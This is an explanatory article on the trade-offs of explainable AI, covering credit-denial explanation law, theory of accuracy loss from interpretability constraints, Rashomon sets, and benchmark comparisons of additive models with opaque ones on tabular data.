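# The costs of explainable AI: accuracy, stored computations, privacy and readers' attention

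## Explanations, stored records and what each costs

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that aims to show people how an artificial intelligence system arrived at its output. Making a system explainable can have four drawbacks. Restricting it to a form that people can follow may make its predictions less accurate. Producing explanations takes extra computation, and keeping the records needed for later ones takes storage. Explanations and stored records can expose private information about the people the system has assessed, or secrets of the company that built it. The system can also produce more explanation than anyone has time to read.

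Researchers disagree about how serious these drawbacks are, especially the loss of accuracy. In *AI RMF 1.0*, a framework for managing the risks of AI, the US standards institute NIST warns only that organisations "might" have to trade accuracy against interpretability in some cases, and interpretability against privacy in others. NIST adds that measuring such a trade-off does not settle what to do about it, because that depends on the values at stake.

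### Models, explanations and records

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Developers train it by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. Practitioners call the output a prediction, even when it concerns the present, as when a model labels an X-ray. A bank's credit model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Most large models today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The numbers that a network computes between input and output are its activations.

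An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. A simple credit scorecard, for example, awards points for income and payment history, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Short lists of if-then rules are also interpretable, as are sums of curves that each depend on a single variable. A model is opaque if a person cannot follow its workings directly, because of its size, its mathematical form or its owner's secrecy. Opacity therefore depends partly on the observer, since a bank can follow a secret scorecard that its applicants cannot see. For an opaque model, engineers can use a separate method after training to produce a post hoc explanation, for example by changing one input at a time and observing how the output changes.

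Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. An explanation describes, in terms a person can understand, how the applicant's details led to the refusal. Transparency is access to the system's workings, meaning its code, the model's internal numbers and the training data. A record is evidence of what happened, for instance that on 3 March version 12 of the model received a stated income of $41,000 and returned a score of 588. A log is the set of records a system stores while it runs. An audit is an examination, often by an outsider, of whether the system or its past decisions met some standard. Publishing the entire neural network might not help the applicant understand the refusal, and the log entry would show her score but not the reasons for it.

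NIST uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did, including what the output means to the user. "Interpretability" causes the most confusion, because many computer scientists use it to describe the form of the model rather than the meaning of the output.

### When people owe an explanation

A working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made an early attempt to consider the costs of explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) sets out its conclusions. The group held that an explanation should let an observer tell how far a particular input influenced the outcome. To do so, the explanation must answer at least one of three questions: (1) what were the main factors in the decision, (2) would changing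 a certain factor have changed the result, and (3) why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases alike? A bank may properly treat income as decisive, but it should not weigh income heavily for one applicant and lightly for a similar one.

An investigator can answer these questions without seeing inside the model. To find out whether race affected a refusal, she can resubmit the application with only the race changed and compare the results. Doshi-Velez and Kortz formalize this by treating the explanation as a second, simpler system, separate from the model. If f is the bank's model and e is the simple rule that explains its decision about applicant x, the rule is faithful when e(x) = f(x) and the two still agree after small changes to x's details. It need not hold for an applicant in quite different circumstances. Anyone who can query both systems can count how often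 they agree, so a regulator could require faithful explanations for a set proportion of decisions and allow more complicated logic in the few cases that need it.

However, the test of changing only the race will not expose a proxy, meaning other data that stands in for a sensitive trait. A model can use proxies to reconstruct a trait that it never received. Shopping data, for example, can be enough to identify a person's age or gender. To look for proxies, the bank has to collect the trait that it may not use, and the authors accept that regulators would then have to stop the bank from using it for anything else. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending.

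Many decisions require no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kortz find three conditions under which society thinks that a decision-maker owes one. First, the decision must have affected somebody else. A man who loses a client's money may have to explain his strategy, but he need not if he loses only his own savings. Second, knowing whether the decision was wrong must be useful, either because the injured person has a remedy or because the next decision could be better. A casino, for example, has no use for the reasons behind a gambler's winning roulette bet. Third, there must be some reason to suspect an error, such as inadequate inputs (the lender never looked at the credit report), a baffling result, or a decision-maker's incentive to serve himself at others' expense. These conditions are matters of degree, so a serious injury can justify an explanation even when the evidence of error is weak.

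The conditions matter because explanations take time and effort. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, which is why the profession expects such explanations from new graduates and seldom from experienced physicians. Explanations from an AI system require engineering work and computing, which burdens small companies most. The effort is not always worthwhile, because people are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons, and having to justify a decision can change it, for better or worse.

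### Reasons given afterwards

The work of explaining a decision comes at different times for people and AI systems. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can still give them later if the patient sues. Doshi-Velez and Kortz assume that people form and keep the necessary information in the ordinary course of deciding, so society can weigh whether an explanation is worth the effort when someone asks for it. An AI system stores this information only if its designers arrange for it, and they may have good reasons not to, since deletion saves space and protects privacy. But nobody can reconstruct and probe a decision once its inputs are gone, so someone has to choose what to store before any dispute arises.

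Designers also have to guess what investigators will ask. If a lender never recorded its applicants' ages, an investigator would have to gather new data to work out which other variables stood in for age. When such information is missing, a court can draw conclusions against the party that should have had it, or the two sides can agree on an acceptable substitute.

AI systems have some advantages over people in explaining decisions. Engineers can build a system that stores its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, which no witness can do. Such a system also feels no social pressure, and that pressure is one reason courts do not make juries explain their verdicts. People can nearly always offer a reason when asked, but this advantage is smaller than it looks because, as the authors note, people report their reasons badly and the answer may be wrong. Users can now also ask a language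 model for its reasons at any time, but without a record of the original exchange, the reply is new text from a new computation.

### A refused loan from four sides

The applicant wants to know what counted against her, so that she can correct a mistake in her file or improve her chances next time. US law entitles her to a short answer, whether or not she suspects an error. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this part of the regulation, requires the reasons to match the factors that the lender actually scored, and says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The lender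 can give a reason as brief as "length of residence", without saying how or why that factor hurt her.

Even with a plain scorecard, someone has to decide which reasons were the principal ones. One method that the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed. Another compares them with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for income and 12 for payment history. If those who barely passed averaged 22 and 20, her largest shortfall is in income (12 points, against 8 for payment history). If all applicants averaged 24 and 30, it is in payment history (18 points, against 14 for income). With thirty factors and room for four reasons, the two methods could produce different but accurate letters about the same refusal.

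An opaque model has no such points to compare, so the lender must first derive an equivalent with a post hoc method. The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that lenders who use machine learning must still give specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) lists the circular as withdrawn in May 2025. However, the commentary on Regulation B contains no exception for complex models.

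European law requires more. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may also be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is almost word for word the second of the Harvard group's questions.

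The lender needs much more than the applicant. Its staff have to find faulty inputs, produce reasons and defend them, so they must either understand the model or have a post hoc method they can trust. A Colorado statute on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, adds to these demands. National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a lender must send a refused consumer a plain-language account of the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days, and must keep compliance records for at least three years. The state's draft rules of August 2026 went further. Under them, a business that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome would not comply, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). The state has since adopted a version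 of the rules, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they extend to automated decisions about existing accounts.

A court examines one disputed decision, often long after it was made. The court needs the log entry, the version of the model that produced the score, and enough access to test the bank's explanation against both. It may also have to rule on a trade secret claim. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making such a claim must give the material to the court or the supervisory authority, which then decides how much of it the customer may see.

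A regulator is more concerned with patterns across many decisions than with a single refusal. Bias that nobody could detect in one file may be clear in the approval rates, so the regulator needs outcomes in bulk, applicants' traits such as race and sex, and a way to check that the lender's explanations are faithful.

### Other ways to hold a system to account

An explanation may be the wrong tool for that last purpose. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents explainability as a condition of accountability, arguing that nobody can assign responsibility for a harm without tracing how the system came to cause it. Doshi-Velez and Kortz treat it as one of several tools. People can also judge a system by statistical evidence about its overall performance, without an account of any single decision: an automatic landing system may have fewer accidents than human pilots, or a loan system may approve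 more men than women when other factors are equal. Such evidence cannot establish who was at fault in a particular case. Theoretical guarantees are stronger but rarer. People trust encryption because of mathematical proofs, and a lottery because it follows a fixed procedure, but a proof requires a problem that someone can state completely, and no one has a complete formal statement of what makes a borrower creditworthy.

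How useful statistical evidence is also depends on the law. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, so the regulation no longer makes lenders liable for neutral practices that merely have unequal results. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that the bureau still prohibits neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies to intentionally favour or harm a protected group. Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the Fair Housing Act and state laws are unchanged, so the change mainly affects credit cards, car loans and other lending not secured by a home. For such lending, a claimant under the federal credit statute now has to show intention, and records of how the lender chose its factors probably matter more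 than before.

Requiring explanations can also do harm, and Doshi-Velez and Kortz describe two ways it might lead to a worse solution. The system may reject any solution that it cannot reduce to factors people understand. Or it may find a better solution, but the person in charge may choose a worse one that is easier to defend in court. Doshi-Velez and Kortz suggest that if the version without explanations makes fewer errors overall, it may be wiser to use that version and monitor whether its errors fall on protected groups or keep falling on the same individuals.

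Despite the costs, they recommend that, for now, AI systems be required to give the explanations that the law would require of a person in the same position. Making a toaster explain why the bread is ready might keep a useful product off the market. For loans, they think society may be willing to accept a "slightly less accurate" system if it can then verify that the system does not discriminate. They gave no figure for "slightly" and wrote that there was little data on the actual costs of explanation. The loss of accuracy depends on how close the best permitted model can come to the truth and on how much data the lender has for finding that model.

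## Why a demand for interpretability can lower accuracy, and when it does not

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) presents a formal framework for analysing how much accuracy a developer loses or gains by requiring a model to be interpretable. At the time, many papers stated as common knowledge that interpretability reduces accuracy, while others reported interpretable models that lost no accuracy. Researchers had no agreed definition of interpretability, so the paper does not define it. It assumes only that someone can judge whether each candidate model is interpretable, and examines how accuracy changes when the developer must choose from those that are.

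### Approximation error and estimation error

Let H be the class of models that a developer is willing to consider, for example all decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes/no questions. Let H_I be the subset that counts as interpretable, perhaps the trees with no more than four questions. A model's risk is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a new case from the same population as the training examples. Nobody can observe the risk directly, so the developer picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk of that model into two parts:

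risk = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the risk of the best model in the class, the one a modeler would find with unlimited data. It includes mistakes no model could avoid, as when two borrowers with identical files behave differently. The estimation error is the extra risk of the model she actually picks. It arises because a limited sample contains coincidences, and a model that fits them looks better in training than it is.

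Restricting the choice to the interpretable models H_I can never reduce the approximation error, because every model in H_I also belongs to H. How much the error rises depends on which models the developer includes in H_I. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. The risk should fall with age and then level off. A linear model adds or subtracts the same amount for each year of age, so it cannot follow that shape however much data it is trained on. A model that adds together a separate curve for each variable can follow it, and a person can still read the model.

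Some constraints can lower a model's accuracy only by a limited amount. Suppose a lender insists that a higher income must never lower an applicant's score. A model that ignores income satisfies this rule, so the best model that obeys the rule is at least as accurate as the best model without income. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) argues that researchers should report the accuracy lost to such a rule next to the accuracy lost by deleting the feature, and finds no earlier work that does so.

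Estimation error, by contrast, tends to fall when the developer is restricted to H_I. The model she picks may have a higher risk than its training error, and the best model in the class may have a lower one. Her loss from not picking the best model is at most the sum of these two gaps, and therefore at most twice the largest gap between training error and risk for any model in the class. Since H_I is a subset of H, its largest gap is no bigger than that of H, so this bound is no larger either.

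How quickly this ceiling falls with more data depends on how flexible the class is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of all pass marks on a single score has a VC dimension of 1, because it can pass or fail any one applicant but cannot fail the higher-scoring of two applicants and pass the other. If d is the VC dimension and m is the number of training examples, the ceiling is roughly proportional to √(d/m), so a class with a hundred times the VC dimension needs about a hundred times the data for the same guarantee. But the guarantee has to cover the worst possible population. On a real population, a very flexible class may behave like a much smaller one, and then the restriction to H_I reduces the need for data only slightly.

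A lower ceiling on estimation error also does not ensure a lower estimation error. Suppose H contains one opaque rule that is never wrong and two readable rules that are wrong 10% and 12% of the time. After a few dozen examples, both readable rules have almost certainly made mistakes, so the developer picks the perfect rule and has no estimation error. If she may choose only between the readable rules, she will often pick the worse one, because a few dozen examples are too few to reliably tell a 10% error rate from a 12% one.

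### How the amount of data decides the outcome

An interpretable model is less accurate than an opaque one if the rise in approximation error exceeds the fall in estimation error. Which change is larger can depend on the amount of data. Suppose a lender's best possible opaque model would misjudge 5% of borrowers and its best possible interpretable model 8%. With 1,000 past loans to learn from, estimation error adds 6 percentage points for the opaque model and 1 for the interpretable model. The totals are 11% and 9%, so the interpretable model is more accurate. If estimation error falls as one over the square root of the number of loans, having 100,000 loans would divide it by ten. The totals would then be 5.6% and 8.1%, so the opaque model would be more accurate.

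| Past loans | Total error, opaque class | Total error, interpretable class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% + 6.0% = 11.0% | 8% + 1.0% = 9.0% |
| 2,800 | 5% + 3.6% = 8.6% | 8% + 0.6% = 8.6% |
| 10,000 | 5% + 1.9% = 6.9% | 8% + 0.3% = 8.3% |
| 100,000 | 5% + 0.6% = 5.6% | 8% + 0.1% = 8.1% |

The two totals are equal when 5 + 6√(1,000/m) = 8 + √(1,000/m), which gives m ≈ 2,800. The interpretable model has the lower error below that sample size, and the opaque model has the lower error above it. A small credit union and a national bank could therefore each be right to choose a different model. The ranking changes with sample size only because the best interpretable model is worse than the best opaque one. If both classes had a best error of 5%, the interpretable model would have the lower error at every sample size, though the difference would shrink as the sample grew.

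When a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can fall in proportion to 1/m, which is much faster than the square-root rate. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that this can cancel the advantage of the smaller class, since H may contain a nearly perfect model that H_I lacks. Suppose the best errors in the example were 0% for the opaque class and 3% for the interpretable one, with the same estimation errors as before at 1,000 loans, and that only the opaque class improved at the faster rate. The lines would then cross at about 1,600 loans.

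A lender that keeps its opaque model and adds post hoc explanations avoids this trade-off. Fazelpour (2024) observes in *Disciplining Deliberation* that many post hoc methods work on any model, so they don't restrict the developer's choice of model, although the explanations may be unreliable. Other demands restrict the choice indirectly. For example, a hospital that needs dependable confidence intervals may choose a linear model because the theory behind its intervals is firmer than that for neural networks.

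### The cost of finding a readable model

So far we have assumed that the developer always finds the model with the fewest training mistakes. In practice the search may take too long to finish, and Dziugaite and colleagues count any accuracy she loses by stopping early as a separate optimization error. Their example, borrowed from a textbook, uses easily read formulas made of three terms joined by OR, where each term is a list of conditions joined by AND. A lender might approve anyone who is (employed AND free of defaults) OR (a homeowner AND a saver) OR (backed by a guarantor AND not bankrupt).

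Suppose the lender has n yes/no facts about each applicant, and some formula of this kind fits all the past decisions perfectly. The obstacle to learning it is computing time. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n, but no algorithm can reliably find a three-term formula in time that grows as a fixed power of n unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

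The problem becomes easy if the developer gives up the readable form. Any three-term formula is equivalent to a list of clauses joined by AND, where each clause takes one condition from each term and joins the three with OR. The lender's formula becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 clauses, one of which is (employed OR a homeowner OR backed by a guarantor). Since each of the n facts can appear as true or false, there are (2n)³ possible clauses. An algorithm can start with all of these clauses and remove every one that an approved applicant fails. The remaining clauses classify every training example correctly.

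With 20 facts, the algorithm starts from 64,000 clauses, which a computer can process easily but are far too many for a person to read. It also needs more examples, because the number required now grows with n³. Both forms can express the correct rule, so neither has any approximation error, and the difficulty comes entirely from requiring the short form. The developer also can't count on translating the result back into that form, because the surviving clauses may not correspond to any three-term formula.

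Hardness results like this one concern the worst case as problems grow, but many practical searches are manageable. Rudin reports that current programs find accurate, sparse decision trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. But according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree, takes up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree-building, which chooses one question at a time. A lender that retrains its model every quarter would hardly notice the difference between one second and two minutes.

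### When many models are almost equally good

The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are almost as accurate as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that when this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that developers can therefore use the set to judge whether a simple, accurate model is likely to exist before they run a long search for one.

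Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set as the models whose training error is no more than a tolerance θ above the lowest in the class. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set. In the easiest version of their argument, the simple models are a random sample from a class of 100,000 complex models. If 1% of the complex models are in the set, the chance that a sample of 526 simple models contains none of them is only about half a percent. Their guarantee requires 5,156 simple models if the share is 0.1%, and 104 if it is 5%.

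Real scorecards and short trees are not random samples, so a second argument avoids assuming that they are. It assumes instead that every good complex model has a simple model whose outputs differ from its own by no more than a small distance δ, and that small changes in output cause only small changes in error. If the Rashomon set is packed with balls of radius δ that do not overlap, each ball contains a simple model. There are therefore at least as many good simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reproduces an illustration in which there are at least four good simple models.

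This argument depends more on the assumption that a simple model lies close by than on the size of the Rashomon set. If every good model has a simple model near it, then so does the best one, and that simple model must be nearly as accurate. The approximation error of H_I is therefore only slightly higher than that of H. A large Rashomon set provides many good simple models, so a search is more likely to find one, and the developer can choose among them for fairness or some other property. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify on real data.

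Having many good models for a task doesn't guarantee that one of them is interpretable. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports on pools of neural networks whose training differed only in random choices, such as the networks' starting values. On pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, every network in the pool performed within a small tolerance of the best one, though fewer did on harder datasets. The pools contained only neural networks, so their similar performance is not evidence that a short rule list would have done as well.

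Semenova and colleagues looked for broader evidence in 38 public datasets. On each they trained five standard kinds of model, from logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and single decision trees to large collections of trees. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling hundreds of thousands of decision trees. Wherever the ratio was comparatively large, all five kinds of model performed within about five percentage points of each other. On some datasets, however, every method also did well when the ratio was tiny. Based on these results, the researchers suggest training several standard models first, which takes little computation. If those models perform alike, they suggest, the search for an interpretable one is probably worth the computation.

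This evidence is compatible with some loss of accuracy. Semenova and colleagues counted a model as almost equally good if its accuracy was within five percentage points of the best model's, although they found that other tolerances made little difference to the pattern. In the loan example, the best interpretable model was three points less accurate than the best opaque one, so it would count as almost equally good, but a lender with 100,000 borrowers would misjudge 3,000 more of them by using it.

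Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that cases with the same recorded facts turn out differently. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noise makes flexible models do badly on new cases, so analysts move to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models is nearly optimal (a higher Rashomon ratio). The paper proves part of this account for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Random noise in the inputs acts as an additional penalty and raises the ratio.

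Rudin argues that whether simple models are less accurate depends on how noisy the problem is. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on luck, and for most noisy problems with data in tables, she holds, very sparse models perform about as well as opaque ones. Enormous neural networks perform best in image recognition, which is noise-free in the sense that a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. She thinks Breiman saw a general conflict between accuracy and simplicity because he counted only linear models and unoptimized trees as simple. When he published his tree-building method in 1984, computers could not have searched for the best small tree.

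Noise alone cannot explain when interpretability lowers accuracy. Rudin counts language among the noise-free problems, yet the next word of a sentence is seldom certain, and large networks still predict it far better than simple models do. Presumably no simple model of language lies close to the good complex ones, so the other condition fails. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, 2026) rejects even this exception, claiming that the trade-off is an artefact of design and that interpretable language models can match opaque ones.

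### Interpretability as a matter of degree

Dziugaite and colleagues treat interpretability as a yes-or-no property, which they admit is a simplification. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a quantity. It finds the most accurate model available at each level of interpretability, and the resulting curve shows how much accuracy is lost as models become more interpretable. In a toy example, a formula estimates a child's age from height and weight. The best formula with both variables has a mean squared error of 0.25, the best with height alone has 0.42, and a formula with neither has 2.04. Limiting the formula to one variable therefore raises the error by 0.17.

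Counting variables doesn't fully measure how easy a formula is to understand, because people take it in piece by piece. The best formula in the example is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with both measurements on a standardized scale. If a teacher introduces weight first, the class starts with a rule that heavier children are younger, and its error of 4.74 is worse than having no formula. If she introduces height first, the error at that stage is 1.13. She could also start with the best height-only formula and then add weight without changing the number that multiplies height. The error is then 0.42 after the first step and 0.39 after the second, so the first step makes more sense but the final formula is less accurate than the best one.

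To compare such options, Bertsimas and colleagues multiply the error after step k by γ^k, where the user chooses γ, and add up the results. A lower sum means a more interpretable model. At γ = 1, the third option scores 0.81 and the best formula, introduced height first, scores 1.38. At γ = 10, which gives far more weight to the later steps, the third option scores 43.2 and the formula scores 36.3, so the formula now ranks as more interpretable. The accuracy lost by requiring interpretability therefore depends on how one measures interpretability, as well as on the data.

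Semenova and colleagues traced a related curve for decision trees from one to seven levels deep. Extra depth first reduced the training error and then stopped helping much, while the share of near-optimal trees fell steeply. All 38 datasets showed at least part of this pattern. A developer who stops adding levels around the point where the error levels off gets a shallower tree and loses little accuracy.

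A concept-based model predicts from features that people can name, such as whether a face is smiling, and a "sidechannel" version also uses numbers without such names. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a training penalty on the use of these extra numbers, which lets a person decide how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the most accurate version of one design scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it.

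Losses in accuracy can also be concentrated in some cases, which an average does not show. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares readable rules with an opaque model for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. When both of the system's interpretable models certified a decision, following them caused essentially no additional loss in performance. For 14.2% of the kidneys, only one of the two certified the decision, and these kidneys accounted for about two-thirds of the additional loss in performance. A hospital could use readable rules for the clear cases and refer the others to a specialist, but not if a single interpretable model has to decide every case.

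### Deciding what is interpretable after seeing the data

The formal model also assumes that the judgement of what counts as interpretable does not depend on the training examples. Developers can easily break this assumption. Suppose a lender has 20 facts about each borrower, and an analyst looks through the training data before choosing four sensible-looking facts for a scorecard. H_I nominally contains only scorecards that use those four. But she would have accepted a different four if the data had favoured them, and there are 4,845 ways to choose four facts from 20. Her choice may reflect coincidences in the sample, so a guarantee calculated for one fixed set of facts understates the estimation error. She can avoid this by choosing the facts before seeing the training data or by using separate data to choose them. Dziugaite and colleagues leave open what happens when the training data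 shape H_I.

People who can understand a model may also improve the data, a benefit the formal model leaves out. In 2007 Rudin began working with a team that predicted fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from dispatchers' trouble tickets and electrical records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which the power company's engineers could understand. Their comments helped the team find faults in the dataset and refine the problem. Rudin credits this with making the predictions more accurate overall. A comparison of models on a fixed dataset would not show this gain, because the corrected data would have helped an opaque model as well.

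## Interpretable and opaque models compared on tabular data

When DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its Explainable AI programme, it included a chart on which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that the chart plots no data and that neither axis has a scale. Even a chart with real numbers would depend on the choice of algorithms. Comparing a tree-building method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018, for example, would mix the effect of interpretability with that of three decades of progress in computing.

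Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. She thinks a loss is especially unlikely on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for income and age. In the New York manhole project, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She also cites COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. With so many answers to enter, clerks who mistype 1% of them will make at least one error on more than half of the forms.

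Rudin also wrote that developers could build some forms of interpretability into image recognition without losing accuracy, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* later extended this claim to even the field's most challenging benchmark datasets. As of 2018, she had not come across a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model. But establishing how often interpretable and opaque models differ in accuracy requires comparisons across many datasets, not just one researcher's projects.

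### How an additive model scores a borrower

The strongest interpretable models in these comparisons are mostly generalized additive models. Such a model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

g(y) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

x₁ might be income and x₂ debts, and f₁ and f₂ are the curves that the training program fits to past loans. For a yes/no outcome, y is the probability of repayment and g converts it into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of repaying to the chance of not repaying. The sum can then take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1.

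Suppose a lender's curve for income runs through these points:

| Yearly income | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | −1.1 |
| $41,000 | −0.4 |
| $60,000 | +0.2 |
| $90,000 or more | +0.5 |

Every applicant starts at 2.0. A woman who earns $41,000 loses 0.4 for her income and 0.5 for her debts, and gains 0.3 for her payment history. Her total is 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% chance of repaying. If she earned $60,000, her total would be 2.0 and her chance 88%. The lender can see from the curves that her debts lowered her total the most, followed by her income.

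Unlike a linear model, this one can give little weight to additional income above $90,000. But it can't represent how one variable changes the effect of another, so a debt of $15,000 lowers an applicant's score by the same number of points whether she earns $30,000 or $300,000. Some designs therefore include a few terms for pairs of variables, which a developer can plot as heat maps.

The designs differ mainly in how they fit the curves. Splines join smooth pieces together. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from many small decision trees, so its curves have steps. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, trained several designs on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the spline model, the effect of age became positive at about 30, rose until about 50, fell slightly until 70 and then rose again. The EBM's curve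 was similar but had sharp jumps at particular ages, which a lender might struggle to justify to a customer. For capital gains, the curves differed in shape from one design to another. Each curve describes its own model exactly, but two lenders using different designs on the same data could show an applicant different curves.

### Additive models against opaque ones

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings for each model, using 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. There could still be a gap on some datasets, so a lender can't tell from this conclusion alone how much performance it might lose by choosing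 an interpretable model.

In an earlier comparison, the same group, Zschech and colleagues, tested five additive models and six common ones on twelve datasets. To show the size of the gaps, the table below compares the EBM with XGBoost, an opaque model that adds together many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The measure for yes/no questions is the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive labels that were right with the share of true cases it found (1 is perfect). The measure for numerical predictions is the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

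| What the model predicts | Cases | Measure | EBM | XGBoost | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car price | 205 | error | 0.083 | 0.097 | EBM |
| Student's grade | 649 | error | 0.730 | 0.800 | EBM |
| Violent crime | 1,994 | error | 0.311 | 0.343 | EBM |
| Safe drinking water | 3,276 | F1 | 0.631 | 0.642 | XGBoost |
| Stroke | 5,110 | F1 | 0.927 | 0.930 | XGBoost |
| Loss of a telecoms customer | 7,043 | F1 | 0.797 | 0.782 | EBM |
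| Loan repayment | 10,459 | F1 | 0.725 | 0.710 | EBM |
| Bicycle rentals | 17,379 | error | 0.060 | 0.041 | XGBoost |
| House value | 20,640 | error | 0.181 | 0.163 | XGBoost |
| Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | F1 | 0.866 | 0.868 | XGBoost |
| Bank deposit | 45,211 | F1 | 0.895 | 0.899 | XGBoost |
| Airline passenger's satisfaction | 103,904 | F1 | 0.945 | 0.963 | XGBoost |

The EBM did better on five of the seven smallest datasets, and XGBoost did better on all of the five largest. We would expect this pattern if the additive form slightly raises approximation error and lowers estimation error, since the reduction in estimation error shrinks as data accumulate. Twelve datasets are too few to establish the pattern, though, and the researchers mostly used default settings, so a tuned XGBoost might have done better on the small datasets.

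On the loan data, another additive model, GAMI-Net, scored highest, at 0.728. Plain logistic regression scored 0.718, ahead of XGBoost. However, the scores varied by about 0.01 between the five parts of the data on which the researchers tested each model, so a different sample of borrowers could easily change the order.

Zschech and colleagues compared the best interpretable model with the best opaque one on each dataset. The largest gaps were 0.012 in F1 score, on the airline data, and 0.019 in error, on the bicycle rental data. They describe these gaps as marginal, but the second looks larger in proportion, since XGBoost's error was about a third lower than the EBM's. The comparison also slightly favors the interpretable models, because it takes the best of seven of them but only the best of four opaque ones. On the airline data, the best interpretable model was ExNN, a neural network whose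 curves each mix many variables, and the researchers found its output hard to interpret. Using the EBM there instead would widen the gap to 0.018.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree and using additive models as a gradual transition to more complex ones. A lender that follows this advice learns how much accuracy each step adds on its own borrowers' data and can stop when the gain is too small to matter.

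### Differences among interpretable models

The choice of interpretable model can affect accuracy more than the choice between an interpretable model and an opaque one. On the bicycle data, linear regression had an error of 0.499, splines 0.182, the EBM 0.060 and XGBoost 0.041. Most of the improvement from linear regression to XGBoost came from replacing straight lines with curves, which a person can still read.

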